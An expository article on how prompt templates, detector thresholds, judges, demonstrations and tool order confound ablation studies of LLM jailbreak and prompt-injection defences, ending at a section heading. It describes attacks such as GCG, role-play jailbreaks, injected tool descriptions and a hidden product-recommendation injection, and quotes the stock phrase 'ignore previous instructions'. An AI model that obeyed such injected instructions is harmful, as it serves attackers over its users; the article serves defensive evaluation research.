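# Confounds in ablation studies of AI safety defences: prompt templates, detector thresholds and the wording of refusals

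## What an ablation of a safety defence measures

A safety defence for a large language model is anything a developer adds to stop the model from giving harmful help or obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in its input. Two kinds of attack matter most here. In a jailbreak, a user words a forbidden request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or the output of a software tool. Defences against either attack usually have several parts, and each part adds delay, memory use or extra model calls, so developers want to know which parts actually stop attacks.

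An *ablation* compares runs with and without one component and is meant to show what that component contributes. The word comes from biology, where it means removing part of an organism, and Allen Newell brought it into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Ablation is now routine in research on safety defences. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) surveyed 19 layered defences and found that evaluations of 16 of them attributed results to individual parts by removing or isolating those parts. A drop in the score can be attributed to the removed component only if nothing else that affects the score differs between the runs, but in tests of language models many other such things can differ.

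### How developers build and test a defence

A *defence component* is one separable part of a defence. It may be text, such as a warning in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message), or a change to the model itself. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) divides the prompt-injection defences in its experiments into fine-tuned models, whose weights developers have updated on labelled safe and unsafe prompts, and external filters that classify an input before the model runs. Such a filter is a *guard*, a separate classifier that blocks inputs before the main model runs or outputs afterwards. Larger systems chain several filters. In the typical layered design that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe, fixed rules block obvious attacks, a second stage catches attacks rephrased to evade the rules, and a slower classifier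 handles borderline inputs. A default rule blocks anything still unresolved.

To test a defence, researchers collect a set of attack requests and insert each one into a *prompt template*. The template is the fixed text and layout around the request: the system prompt, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and any delimiters around untrusted material. The system answers or refuses. A *judge*, which can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model, then labels each response as harmful, harmless or a refusal. The labels give the *attack success rate* (ASR):

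ASR = attack attempts that the judge counts as successful ÷ all attack attempts

Any such rate depends on the judge's rule. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) states its rule for the opposite error, the refusal of harmless requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classifies each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and a partial refusal counts as half a refusal. The researchers labelled 250 responses by hand and disagreed with GPT-4o on two, both on the border between partial and full refusal. The judge therefore applied its rule reliably there, but counting partial refusals as full ones would have produced a different rate from the same responses. A judge also has to distinguish *refusal form*, meaning the wording, position and length of a refusal, from whether the system withheld harmful help.

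A low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence that a defence works, since a system that refuses every request scores 0%. A *benign arm*, which runs the same test on harmless requests, shows whether the defence distinguishes them from harmful ones or refuses both. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues that researchers should always measure ASR and refusals of harmless requests together, and observes that defence papers rarely do so thoroughly.

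Detectors need two rates for the same reason. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score exceeds the *detector threshold*. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) describe the outcome:

TPR = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks

FPR = benign inputs flagged ÷ all benign inputs

The gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested blocked 10,084 of 12,500 malicious prompts and 520 of 12,500 harmless ones, which gives a TPR of 80.67% and an FPR of 4.16%. Lowering a detector's threshold can raise both rates but never reduce either. The threshold therefore sets the detector's operating point, and a higher TPR is not evidence of a better detector unless the FPR is also known.

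### One number, four choices

Write *c* for the component (1 if present, 0 if absent), *p* for the prompt template, *θ* for the detector threshold and *j* for the judge. With the model and the attacks held fixed, the measured result is a function of all four, R(c, p, θ, j), and the effect that an ablation should report is

E = R(0, p, θ, j) − R(1, p, θ, j)

When R is an attack success rate, a positive E means the component lowers it. The subtraction isolates the component's effect only if *p*, *θ* and *j* take the same values in both terms. A *confound* is something other than the component that differs between the compared runs and affects the result. A *matched baseline* is a comparison run that is the same as the defended run except for the component under test.

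Changing only the prompt template can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for strings of text that break a model's refusal, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They tried several set-ups that a competent researcher might have picked in good faith. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's own template, 85% with the default template in Hugging Face's software library, and 47% with the system message left out. The defences were the same each time, but a paper could present a fall from 85% to 47% as a considerable success for a defence. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4-series models, found that small changes to a request's wording can also shift refusals, even when the meaning stays the same.

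Even *c* = 0 needs a definition. Removing a warning from a prompt is simple, but a stage in a chain of filters can be absent in more than one sense. *Deletion* switches the stage off. *Constant substitution* keeps it in place but fixes its answer to one value, such as "malicious", for every input. After a deletion, the researcher must still decide what happens to the inputs the stage would have received. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that deletion also removes the rule for selecting those inputs and the rule for unanswered cases. Constant substitution keeps both rules, so it tests only the stage's answers.

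### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. An undefended model has an ASR of 50% under template A and 30% under template B. A developer adds a component, tests the defended system under template B and measures 28%. Set against the 50%, the component seems to remove 22 percentage points. Set against the matched baseline of 30%, it removes 2. The larger figure splits exactly:

50 − 28 = (50 − 30) + (30 − 28) = 20 + 2

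Twenty points come from the change of template, and two from adding the component once template B is in place.

| ASR (invented) | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the component | 50% | 30% |
| With the component | not measured | 28% |

The experiment is a two-by-two design with one cell missing, the defended system under template A. That cell matters because the component's 2-point effect under template B may not hold under A. If the defended system would score 48% under A, the component removes 2 points under either template, and the effects of template and component add. If it would score 30%, the component removes 20 points under A but only 2 under B.

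An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size here is the difference between the two effects, 20 − 2 = 18 points. The average of the two effects, called the main effect, is 11 points, which does not match the effect under either template. One plausible explanation is that template B and the component serve the same function, so adding either one has little effect when the other is already present.

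An interaction can also make an effect larger or reverse its sign. In *Two-factor designs*, Krzywinski and Altman (2014) describe a hypothetical drug that raises blood-sugar readings in the liver by 0.5 units alone and by 2 units in the presence of a second drug. In another of their cases, the effects have opposite signs and average to zero. An experimenter who varied one drug at a time would miss both patterns. Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, criticises this one-at-a-time method, which many engineers learn. An ordinary ablation uses the same method, so a matched pair of runs gives the component's effect in only one setting. Covering two values for each of the four choices takes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but varying the judge adds little work, because researchers can rescore stored responses without attacking the model again.

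The 2-point difference may also be noise. On 150 requests, 30% is 45 successes and 28% is 42. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. A paired test is more sensitive because it counts only the requests whose outcome changed. But even if three attacks newly fail and none newly succeeds, the exact paired test gives p = 0.25. The developer could not conclude from this that the component is useless. Cohen (1995) warns in *Experimental Methods for Artificial Intelligence* that failing to demonstrate an influence is much easier than demonstrating one.

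### False effects, hidden effects and misplaced credit

A choice made for the test can look like an effect of the defence. In the invented example, this happens if template B belongs to the test rig and will not ship with the product, because customers who install the component will never get the 20 points. The choice of detector threshold can cause the same problem. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that researchers easily produce over-optimistic results by calibrating thresholds on the test data. The threshold then suits the particular attacks in the test, and the detector may do much worse on real traffic.

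A test choice can also hide a real effect. Cohen describes floor and ceiling effects, which arise when the test problems are too hard or too easy for both arms. If template B had already reduced the undefended ASR to 1%, even an excellent component could lower it by at most 1 percentage point. Coding errors can also hide an effect. Beyer and colleagues found that handling whitespace incorrectly can cut GCG's success rate against Llama-2-7B by 28%. If both arms had this error, they would still be matched, but the defence would have fewer successful attacks to prevent.

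Researchers can also credit a real effect to the wrong component. Cohen's *The Concept of Control* (1995), a section of the same textbook, recounts a case from AIDS research. Scientists at Britain's Medical Research Council infected human cells with SIV, a virus related to HIV, inactivated them and gave them to four macaques as a vaccine. Three of the four resisted live virus. Everyone assumed that the viral component had protected them, until the team gave four other macaques uninfected human cells and two of those also resisted the virus. Groups of four are too small to settle which component gave the protection, but the late control showed that the human cells alone were a serious candidate.

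The invented figures can illustrate misplaced credit as well as a false effect. If the developer ships template B together with the component, users do get the drop from 50% to 28%. The only mistake is crediting the component with that drop, which matters when somebody reuses the component under another template.

Even a perfectly matched ablation may use weaker attacks than a determined adversary would. It then correctly measures what the component contributes against those attacks, but gives little evidence about stronger ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that 7 of 9 defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) relied on an effect that hindered standard attacks but that other attacks could get around. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed a similar problem for language models by fully or substantially breaking 12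 well-known defences, and criticised the reuse of fixed sets of old attack prompts.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest attack success rate (ASR) averaged 21.7% across defences under fixed attacks and 41.8% under attacks that adapt to the defence. Using the same prompt template with and without the defence would not have closed this gap, and stronger attacks would not fix a comparison in which the templates differ. The two problems overlap when an attack fails even without the defence, which leaves no effect to measure. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore includes attacking a similar undefended model and verifying that the attacks succeed.

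### Where the concern comes from

Worries about experimental control go back to the early years of machine learning as a discipline. Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, held that the field would depend on experiments because most learning algorithms are too complex for formal analysis, and that its researchers were lucky to control so many factors. According to Cohen, control requires two conditions that differ only in the variable under study, with every "extraneous variable" (any other influence on the result) the same in both. He also recognised that researchers control directly only for the alternative explanations they find plausible, and that an effect may still come from the studied variable interacting with one that they held constant.

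In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) objected that papers too often proposed many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single change had produced the whole gain. In their clearest example, Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of improvements that earlier papers had attributed to new network architectures. The gains came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. When the models were compared on equal terms, the LSTM, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. It had previously done worse because it was poorly tuned, much as the undefended model in the invented example did worse because it lacked template B.

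Lipton and Steinhardt, however, call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and recommend robustness checks and error analysis as other approaches. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) later named the fault "bad credit assignment" and called for baselines and proposed models to be trained in comparable settings.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends ablations that remove combinations of defence components, but treats them as a special case relevant to a minority of evaluations. That classification suits layered defences poorly. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. One pitfall is spurious correlation, as when a detector learns to recognise the network region that the attacks in its training data came from rather than the attacks themselves.

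*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends Arp and colleagues' catalogue to anyone designing an experiment, but the catalogue only partly fits prompt-based defences. Its "inappropriate baseline" heading covers comparisons with too few other methods, not a baseline that ran under a different template. A judge misled by the form of a refusal would have to go under "label inaccuracy", which Arp and colleagues wrote with malware labels and network attacks in mind.

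## How prompt wording and layout can produce or reverse a defence's effect

A defence made of text shares the prompt with the developer's other instructions, any worked examples, the user's request and whatever documents the model reads. An ablation that keeps this surrounding text fixed tests the defence in only one setting. Researchers found in 2024 that including a default system prompt changed safety scores a great deal for one model family and little for another. Two studies from early 2026 examined how defences depend on the surrounding text. One adds the same examples to two differently worded system prompts, and the other changes the position and vocabulary of harmless text that a defended model reads.

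### The same examples under two system prompts

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of adding few-shot demonstrations to two kinds of system prompt. These demonstrations are short example exchanges that a developer places before the user's request to show the model how to respond. The role-oriented prompt describes what the model is and begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant". The task-oriented prompt describes the job and begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses to user queries". Both then order the model to refuse harmful requests, so they differ less than their names suggest.

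Each set of demonstrations has three exchanges. In the general set, the assistant answers harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is. In the refusal set, it declines harmful ones, such as how to hack into someone's account. Wang and colleagues define the effect of adding a set as

Δ(s, F) = SafeRate(s ⊕ F) − SafeRate(s)

Here *s* is the system prompt, *F* is the set of demonstrations, and ⊕ means joining the texts end to end. The safe rate is the share of responses that the judge, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, labels safe, so it equals 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR). A positive Δ means the demonstrations helped.

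The requests came from four benchmarks: AdvBench (520 harmful instructions), HarmBench (300), SG-Bench (1,442) and XSTest (450, chosen to detect excessive refusal). The researchers wrapped each request in six kinds of jailbreak, such as asking the model to play an amoral character, so AdvBench alone produced 3,120 attack prompts. They report Δ for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Pangu-Embedded-7B is from Huawei, Llama-2-7B-Chat is from Meta and the other three are from Alibaba. Qwen3-8B-Think is Qwen3-8B in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

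| Change in safe rate on AdvBench (percentage points) | Role prompt + general | Role prompt + refusals | Task prompt + general | Task prompt + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

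Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations have opposite effects under the two prompts. They report average changes of +2.0 points on the general set and +2.2 on the refusal set under the role prompt, and −6.6 and −8.7 under the task prompt.

Those averages cover different models. The task-prompt figures include Qwen3-8B-Think, whose safe rate fell in every combination, but the role-prompt figures exclude it. Over all five models, the role-prompt averages are +0.1 and −0.9, which is no benefit. Without Qwen3-8B-Think, they are +1.4 and +2.2. The published +2.0 matches the average of only the three models that improved.

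The reversal is also less common than the averages imply. The same demonstrations raised the safe rate under the role prompt and lowered it under the task prompt in only two models, Pangu-Embedded-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat. The average effect across all four benchmarks was negative for every combination, at −0.6 and −0.9 points under the role prompt and −3.0 and −4.0 points under the task prompt, with standard deviations of 3.1 to 7.6 points.

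A weaker claim holds up better, namely that demonstrations do worse under the task prompt than under the role prompt. Wang and colleagues call Δ an interaction effect, but it is the effect of the demonstrations under one prompt. The interaction itself is:

Δ(role, F) − Δ(task, F)

Over all five models, the difference is 0.1 + 6.6 = 6.7 points for the general set and −0.9 + 8.7 = 7.8 points for the refusal set. For the refusal set it favours the role prompt in every model, by between 2.1 and 18.1 points, while for the general set it ranges from −3.7 points in Qwen3-8B to 21.8 in Qwen-7B-Chat. The Qwen3-8B result does not look like a fluke, because general demonstrations raised the model's safe rate under the task prompt on AdvBench, and on HarmBench its safe rate was 8.4 points higher with demonstrations than with the task prompt alone. The effect of demonstrations therefore depends on the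 model as well as the prompt, and a developer who read only the averages would remove demonstrations that were helping Qwen3-8B.

The experiment has no arm with demonstrations but no system prompt, which an ablation of the system prompt would need. Qwen-7B-Chat's safe rate was 79.0% with no defence, 96.5% with the task prompt, and 75.3% with the task prompt and general demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the task prompt adds 17.5 points. With them, it seems to lower the safe rate by 3.7 points, but that figure compares a run with demonstrations to one without. The task prompt would still be adding about 15 points if demonstrations alone gave a safe rate of 60%, but it would be doing harm if they gave 79%.

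The combinations weren't tested on benign requests either. Wang and colleagues report XSTest refusals for each model but not for each defence, and they measured those refusals with the jailbreak text still wrapped around the requests. Some of the gains in safe rate could come from a model refusing more requests of all kinds.

They argue that under the role prompt, examples of safe behaviour act as evidence that the model is playing a safe assistant, and the model updates towards that role roughly according to Bayes' rule. Under the task prompt, they argue, the examples take attention away from the instruction. Attention weights sum to 1, so if the instruction has length L₀ and the examples have length L_F, the instruction's expected share shrinks roughly as L₀ ÷ (L₀ + L_F).

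But this second argument applies equally to the role prompt, which appears in the same place with the same added text. If it were right, longer demonstrations should also do more damage. Wang and colleagues describe the refusal set as the longer one, yet Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-7B-Chat lost more under the task prompt with the general set. Three exchanges in which the assistant simply answers the question may instead encourage the model to answer the next one too. The researchers did not measure attention, and they list their proposed mechanisms as hypotheses among the study's limitations.

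### Fine-tuning a model to ignore injected instructions

A defence trained into the model can also depend on the template. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* examined StruQ and SecAlign, two fine-tuning methods against prompt injection. StruQ uses reserved delimiters to divide the prompt into an instruction field and a data field, and trains the model to give the instruction field priority. SecAlign builds on this by training the model to prefer a desirable response over an undesirable one to the same prompt.

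Neither method directly teaches a model what malicious intent is. Training only reduces errors on the examples supplied, and in many such collections the attacks look alike: they come late in the prompt and use stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Write *z* for the label of a prompt *x* (benign or attack) and φ(x) for a surface feature, such as where a command stands. The paper's hypothesis is that a model will learn a shortcut when

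I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If position predicts the label better than intent does, a model can score well in training by using position alone.

The researchers looked for three shortcuts. A defence with position bias rejects harmless text because it comes late in the prompt. One with token trigger bias rejects harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. One with topic generalisation bias does badly on subjects that its training data did not cover. All the test inputs were harmless, so every rejection was an error.

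#### Position

For the position test, the researchers put two unrelated questions from the same benchmark in one prompt and scored each answer separately. The questions came from GPQA (100 graduate-level science questions), MMLU (1,204 questions across 57 subjects) and AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems, none of which any model solved). They compared the ordinary instruction-following versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with versions trained with StruQ or SecAlign.

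| Rejected questions | MMLU, placed first | MMLU, placed second | GPQA, placed first | GPQA, placed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama-3 + StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-3 + SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral + StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral + SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

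On MMLU, the rejection rate for the second question rises from below 5% without a defence to as much as 90% with one. The researchers counted as a rejection not only an explicit refusal but any response from which they could not extract a valid answer, including an empty one. A model that answered the first question and stopped would therefore count as rejecting the second. This may be common, since they also found that StruQ made Llama-3's responses much shorter.

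The Llama-3 prompts confound a question's position with its field, because their template puts the first question in the user's turn and the second behind a marker that opens a separate input field. StruQ trains a model to give that kind of field lower priority, so a StruQ model that leaves the second question unanswered may be responding to the marker rather than to position. The Mistral results are better evidence for position bias because that template puts both questions in the same instruction block. Rejection still rose from 2.4% to 62.2% with StruQ and from 1.1% to 89.6% with SecAlign.

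A second problem is that *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* is inconsistent about the undefended rows. One passage states that they come from prompts with a single question, while another states that the researchers tested all models both ways. If the undefended models saw one question and the defended models two, the undefended rows are not a matched baseline for the defended ones. The comparison within a defended model would still be valid, because both questions were in the same prompt. The problem also doesn't affect a further test, in which the researchers gave undefended Mistral and its StruQ version 173 prompts of five MMLU questions each. The undefended model kept responding throughout, while the StruQ model's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

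#### Trigger words

The trigger-word test measured whether a model or guard would label a harmless prompt as an injection. It compared 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks with roughly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts from two other collections. The guard LakeraGuard wrongly flagged 58.5% of the prompts with trigger words and 9.1% of the ordinary ones. The paper's claim that a single trigger token adds as much as 50% false refusals comes from this 49.4-point gap.

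The claim is too strong in two ways. Each of the 113 prompts contained three trigger words, not one. The ordinary prompts also differed from them in many other respects, so the gap reflects those differences as well as the trigger words. To test the effect of the words themselves, the researchers deleted them from the same 113 prompts and ran the guards again.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts flagged | Trigger prompts flagged | Same prompts without triggers | Gap from ordinary prompts | Fall after removal |
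|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 40.1 | 30.1 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% | 49.4 | 10.9 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 21.4 | 8.0 |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 21.7 | 0.9 |

For LakeraGuard, the trigger words account for about 11 points of the 49-point gap. The other 38 or so remain after the words are removed, so something else about those prompts causes the guard to flag them. For Deepset, removing the trigger words changed the verdict on only one of 113 prompts. For PromptGuard2, by contrast, the 4.1-point gap understates the trigger words' effect of 9.8 points, because without those words it made fewer errors on these prompts than on the ordinary ones.

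Removing a word also shortens the prompt and can make a sentence ungrammatical. The researchers therefore planned another control, in which they would insert a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. They report that such terms did not raise the rejection rate, but give no figures.

The fine-tuned models reacted much less than the most sensitive guards. The refusal rate of Llama-3 with SecAlign rose from 0% on ordinary prompts to 15.9% on trigger prompts, and that of Mistral with SecAlign stayed at or near zero on both. These results do not support the paper's statement that triggers raise refusals by 40–50% across both fine-tuned models and guards, because only ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard show gaps of that size.

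#### Topic

The evidence for topic bias is the weakest of the three. Average accuracy over GPQA, MMLU and AIME fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama-3 after StruQ training, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral after SecAlign training. The researchers attribute the loss to unfamiliar subjects, but they don't report accuracy on familiar subjects, which is needed to test that explanation. Fine-tuning that made a model worse at everything would give the same result.

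A question's position in the prompt may also have affected these numbers. The paper describes the topic test as using single questions, yet five of the test's six averages are within 0.1 point of those from the position test, which put two questions in each prompt. Counting only MMLU questions placed first removes most of this problem, and on those the defended models' accuracy is 8.0 to 15.6 points lower than that of their undefended versions. Some general damage is therefore likely, but considerably less than the paper's upper figure of 40%.

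### When the attack always comes last

Position bias matters for ablations because many prompt injection tests append the attack to the end of the material the model reads. On such a test, a model that recognises injected commands and one that ignores whatever comes last would both have an ASR of zero. Removing the fine-tuning would raise both ASRs by the same amount, so the ablation can't distinguish the two models unless the layout also changes.

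| Layout | Model that recognises attacks | Model that ignores the last segment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, then attack | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Two harmless requests | Model answers both | Model answers only the first |
| Attack, then harmless request | Attack fails, model answers the request | Attack may succeed, model ignores the request |

A benign arm helps only if it puts harmless text where the attacks normally appear. Mistral with SecAlign rejected 1.1% of MMLU questions placed first, but 89.6% of harmless questions placed where the attack usually goes. A benign arm made of single questions would probably have shown a rejection rate close to the lower figure.

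These results don't show that StruQ and SecAlign work by position alone. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* included no attacks, so it doesn't show how far the defences' ASR would rise if the attacks came earlier in the prompt. A position rule can be useful in a product where untrusted text always comes last and never contains a legitimate request. But the benefit then depends on both the model and the layout, and a developer could lose it by putting the trusted instruction after the retrieved documents. Other layout features need the same check, including the order of the tools listed in an agent's prompt.

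### A neutral text of equal length

Moving text around tests for position. A different control is necessary when the component is itself an added piece of text, such as a warning in the system prompt. Adding a warning changes the content of the prompt, but it also makes the prompt longer, pushes later text further down and gives the model one more instruction to process. Any of these could alter the result. The remedy is a third arm with a neutral text of about the same length in the same slot. If R is the ASR, the apparent effect of the warning splits into two parts:

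R(no text) − R(warning) = [R(no text) − R(neutral text)] + [R(neutral text) − R(warning)]

The difference in ASR between no text and neutral text measures the effect of adding any text at all, while the difference between neutral text and the warning measures the effect of the warning's content. If the neutral text lowers the ASR as much as the warning does, the reduction is not due to the warning's wording.

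Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used a control of this kind in a study of reasoning errors rather than of a safety defence. They asked models to rate, for instance, how much a co-worker's emails to the boss had to do with a lost promotion, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). The evidence was ambiguous, but most models' ratings leaned towards a connection. A reminder to weigh alternative explanations and acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average rating of Llama-8B-IT from 5.94 to 4.90 and that of Gemma-2-9b-IT from 5.12 to 3.80.

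The reminder also changed the models' internal activity. The researchers measured this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret. To test whether any added instruction would do the same, they wrote a placeholder of roughly equal length. For the promotion scenario, the placeholder was an instruction to read carefully, follow the rating scale and justify the answer. Both texts shifted features related to sentence structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially strengthened features related to analysis and causal reasoning, and weakened those tied to details of the story.

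This is good evidence that the reminder's content caused the internal shift. It does not show whether the content also caused the change in ratings, because Mai and colleagues report the placeholder's effect on activations but not on answers. An ablation of a safety warning would need to measure both ASR and the refusal rate on harmless requests with the placeholder in the prompt.

Neutral text is hard to choose because the control text can have effects of its own. A request to read carefully may improve a model's judgement, and random characters may resemble an attack. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the general demonstrations partly control for format because they occupy the same slot as the refusal demonstrations and contain the same number of exchanges. But they show an assistant that complies every time, so they are hardly neutral in a test of whether a model refuses.

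### A comparison with identical scaffolding

A researcher testing several text defences can also keep everything around them the same. Paeng (2026) did this in *The Injection Paradox*, in an experiment on product recommendations. Anthropic's Claude models read 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and picked the two best products. One of the four documents about a lesser-known Edifier product contained a hidden injection telling the models to recommend it. The injection backfired, reducing the share of trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 picked the product from 54% to 8%, and from 26% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

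A successful defence would bring the product back to its normal rate. Paeng tried four short texts in the system prompt, each in 50 trials per model. All four versions had the same role description ("You are a wireless earbud recommendation AI"), required output format, user request and documents.

| Text added to the system prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
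| Warning about prompt injection | 20% | 6% |
| Injection warning plus list of product criteria | 34% | 6% |
| List of product criteria only | 36% | 22% |

In Paeng's tests on Opus, the list of criteria (noise cancellation, battery, codec, water resistance and price) adds 28 points alone and the injection warning alone adds 12. Together they add 26 points, rather than the 40 expected if the effects were additive, an interaction of −14 points. The warning therefore contributes nothing once the list is present. If Paeng had tested only the combined text, the 26-point gain would have looked like an effect of the warning.

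The warning may even do harm on Sonnet, where adding it to the list of criteria cut the rate from 22% (11 of 50 trials) to 6% (3 of 50). These counts are small, and the warning's effect without the list is not clearly distinguishable from chance on either model. Still, removing the warning from the combined text in an ablation would show almost no change on Opus and an improvement on Sonnet.

As printed, the criteria-only version lacks the heading "Security Guideline – must comply", which opens the other three. The contrast between the combined text and the criteria alone therefore reflects the heading as well as the warning. The general warning also includes an instruction to base the recommendation on objective specifications, without listing them, so it partly overlaps with the criteria.

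The undefended 8% needs a separate check because every gain in the table is measured against it. Paeng took the figure from the main experiment instead of running that arm again alongside the defences. The baseline looks well matched in some respects, since the system prompt printed for that experiment appears to have the same role line and output format as the defended ones, and the trials used the same sequence of random seeds, which fix the order of the documents. However, the models may have changed between the two runs. Paeng collected the data between February and May 2026 and warns that providers may update a model without changing its name.

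The undefended prompt also has no additional block of text. The comparison can therefore separate the criteria from the warning, which each have their own arm, but it cannot separate either from the presence of an extra instruction. Paeng did control for length elsewhere, by replacing the document that would have carried the injection with a clean one about three times as long. The product's rate rose by 12 points on Opus and 14 on Sonnet, although neither rise was statistically significant. Document length is therefore an unlikely cause of the original fall, even though the longer document also contained more praise for the product. The guideline block would need a similar control, using a few sentences of about the same length, under the same heading, that mention neither manipulation nor how to choose earbuds.

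## Tool order and three prompt defences on Agent Security Bench

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Its prompt lists those tools in some order. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found that on Agent Security Bench, a public benchmark, this order depended on a random number that nobody had chosen, and that changing the order changed which attacks succeeded. They then examined whether the measured effects of the benchmark's three prompt defences were larger than changes in tool order could explain.

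### How the order became random

Agent Security Bench (ASB) includes a prompt-injection test with 400 cases. In each of its ten scenarios, the agent plays a role such as financial analyst or medical advisor and has two harmless tools. Each case adds one of 40 attacker tools written for that scenario, with an injected instruction in the tool's description. If the agent calls the attacker tool, the simulated tool returns a text containing the attacker's goal. The scorer counts the attack as successful only if that text appears in the transcript.

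ASB's code collects the tool names in a Python set, which is unordered, and then turns the set into a list. The order of the list depends on hashes that Python computes from the names, using a seed that changes each time a program starts. ASB does not fix this seed, so two runs of the same test can list the same tools in a different order.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B played a psychological counsellor and the attacker tool was called DiagnosisManipulation. The attack failed when one seed put that tool last and succeeded when another put it first.

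Bounite and Iklassov call the seed *content-free state*, meaning a detail of a run that is not part of the claim under test and carries no information about the agent, attack or defence. Other examples are the rule for sorting tools, the server that runs the model and the rule for scoring a crashed run. Whether a detail is content-free depends on the claim. If the claim is about an attacker who can choose where a tool appears in the list, the tool's position is part of the attack.

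### Why the attack success rate barely moved

The researchers ran seven open-weight agents on a server set up to give the same output every time. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server changed no verdicts. Changing the seed altered 14.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average and 17.0% at most, while the averages for the other six agents were between 2.3% and 9.5%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's ASR varied by at most 5 points across five seeds.

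The ASR hides most of the changes because it records only their net effect. Suppose that *a* attacks newly succeed and *b* newly fail out of *n* cases:

Share of verdicts changed = (a + b) ÷ n

Change in ASR = (a − b) ÷ n

If 40 attacks newly succeed and 28 newly fail out of 400, 17% of the verdicts change but the ASR rises by only 3 points. Gemma-3-27B had the same ASR, 8.2%, with both seeds, although 7% of its verdicts differed between them.

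Tool order accounts for these changes. The researchers made 20,770 comparisons, each of one case under two seeds. Both seeds produced the same tool order in 5,439 of them. All 1,313 changed verdicts were among the other 15,331, where the order differed. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that lists tools in a fixed order, changing the seed altered none of 397 verdicts.

Repeated runs with a fixed seed cannot reveal this problem, because a benchmark can give identical results on every rerun and still depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends several runs per task, having found that single-run scores of coding agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Extra runs help with whatever varies between them, but a fixed seed is the same in every run. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the typical variation from changing a prompt while keeping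 its meaning was 11 to 58 times larger than the variation from plain reruns.

### Sorting the tools made the bias larger

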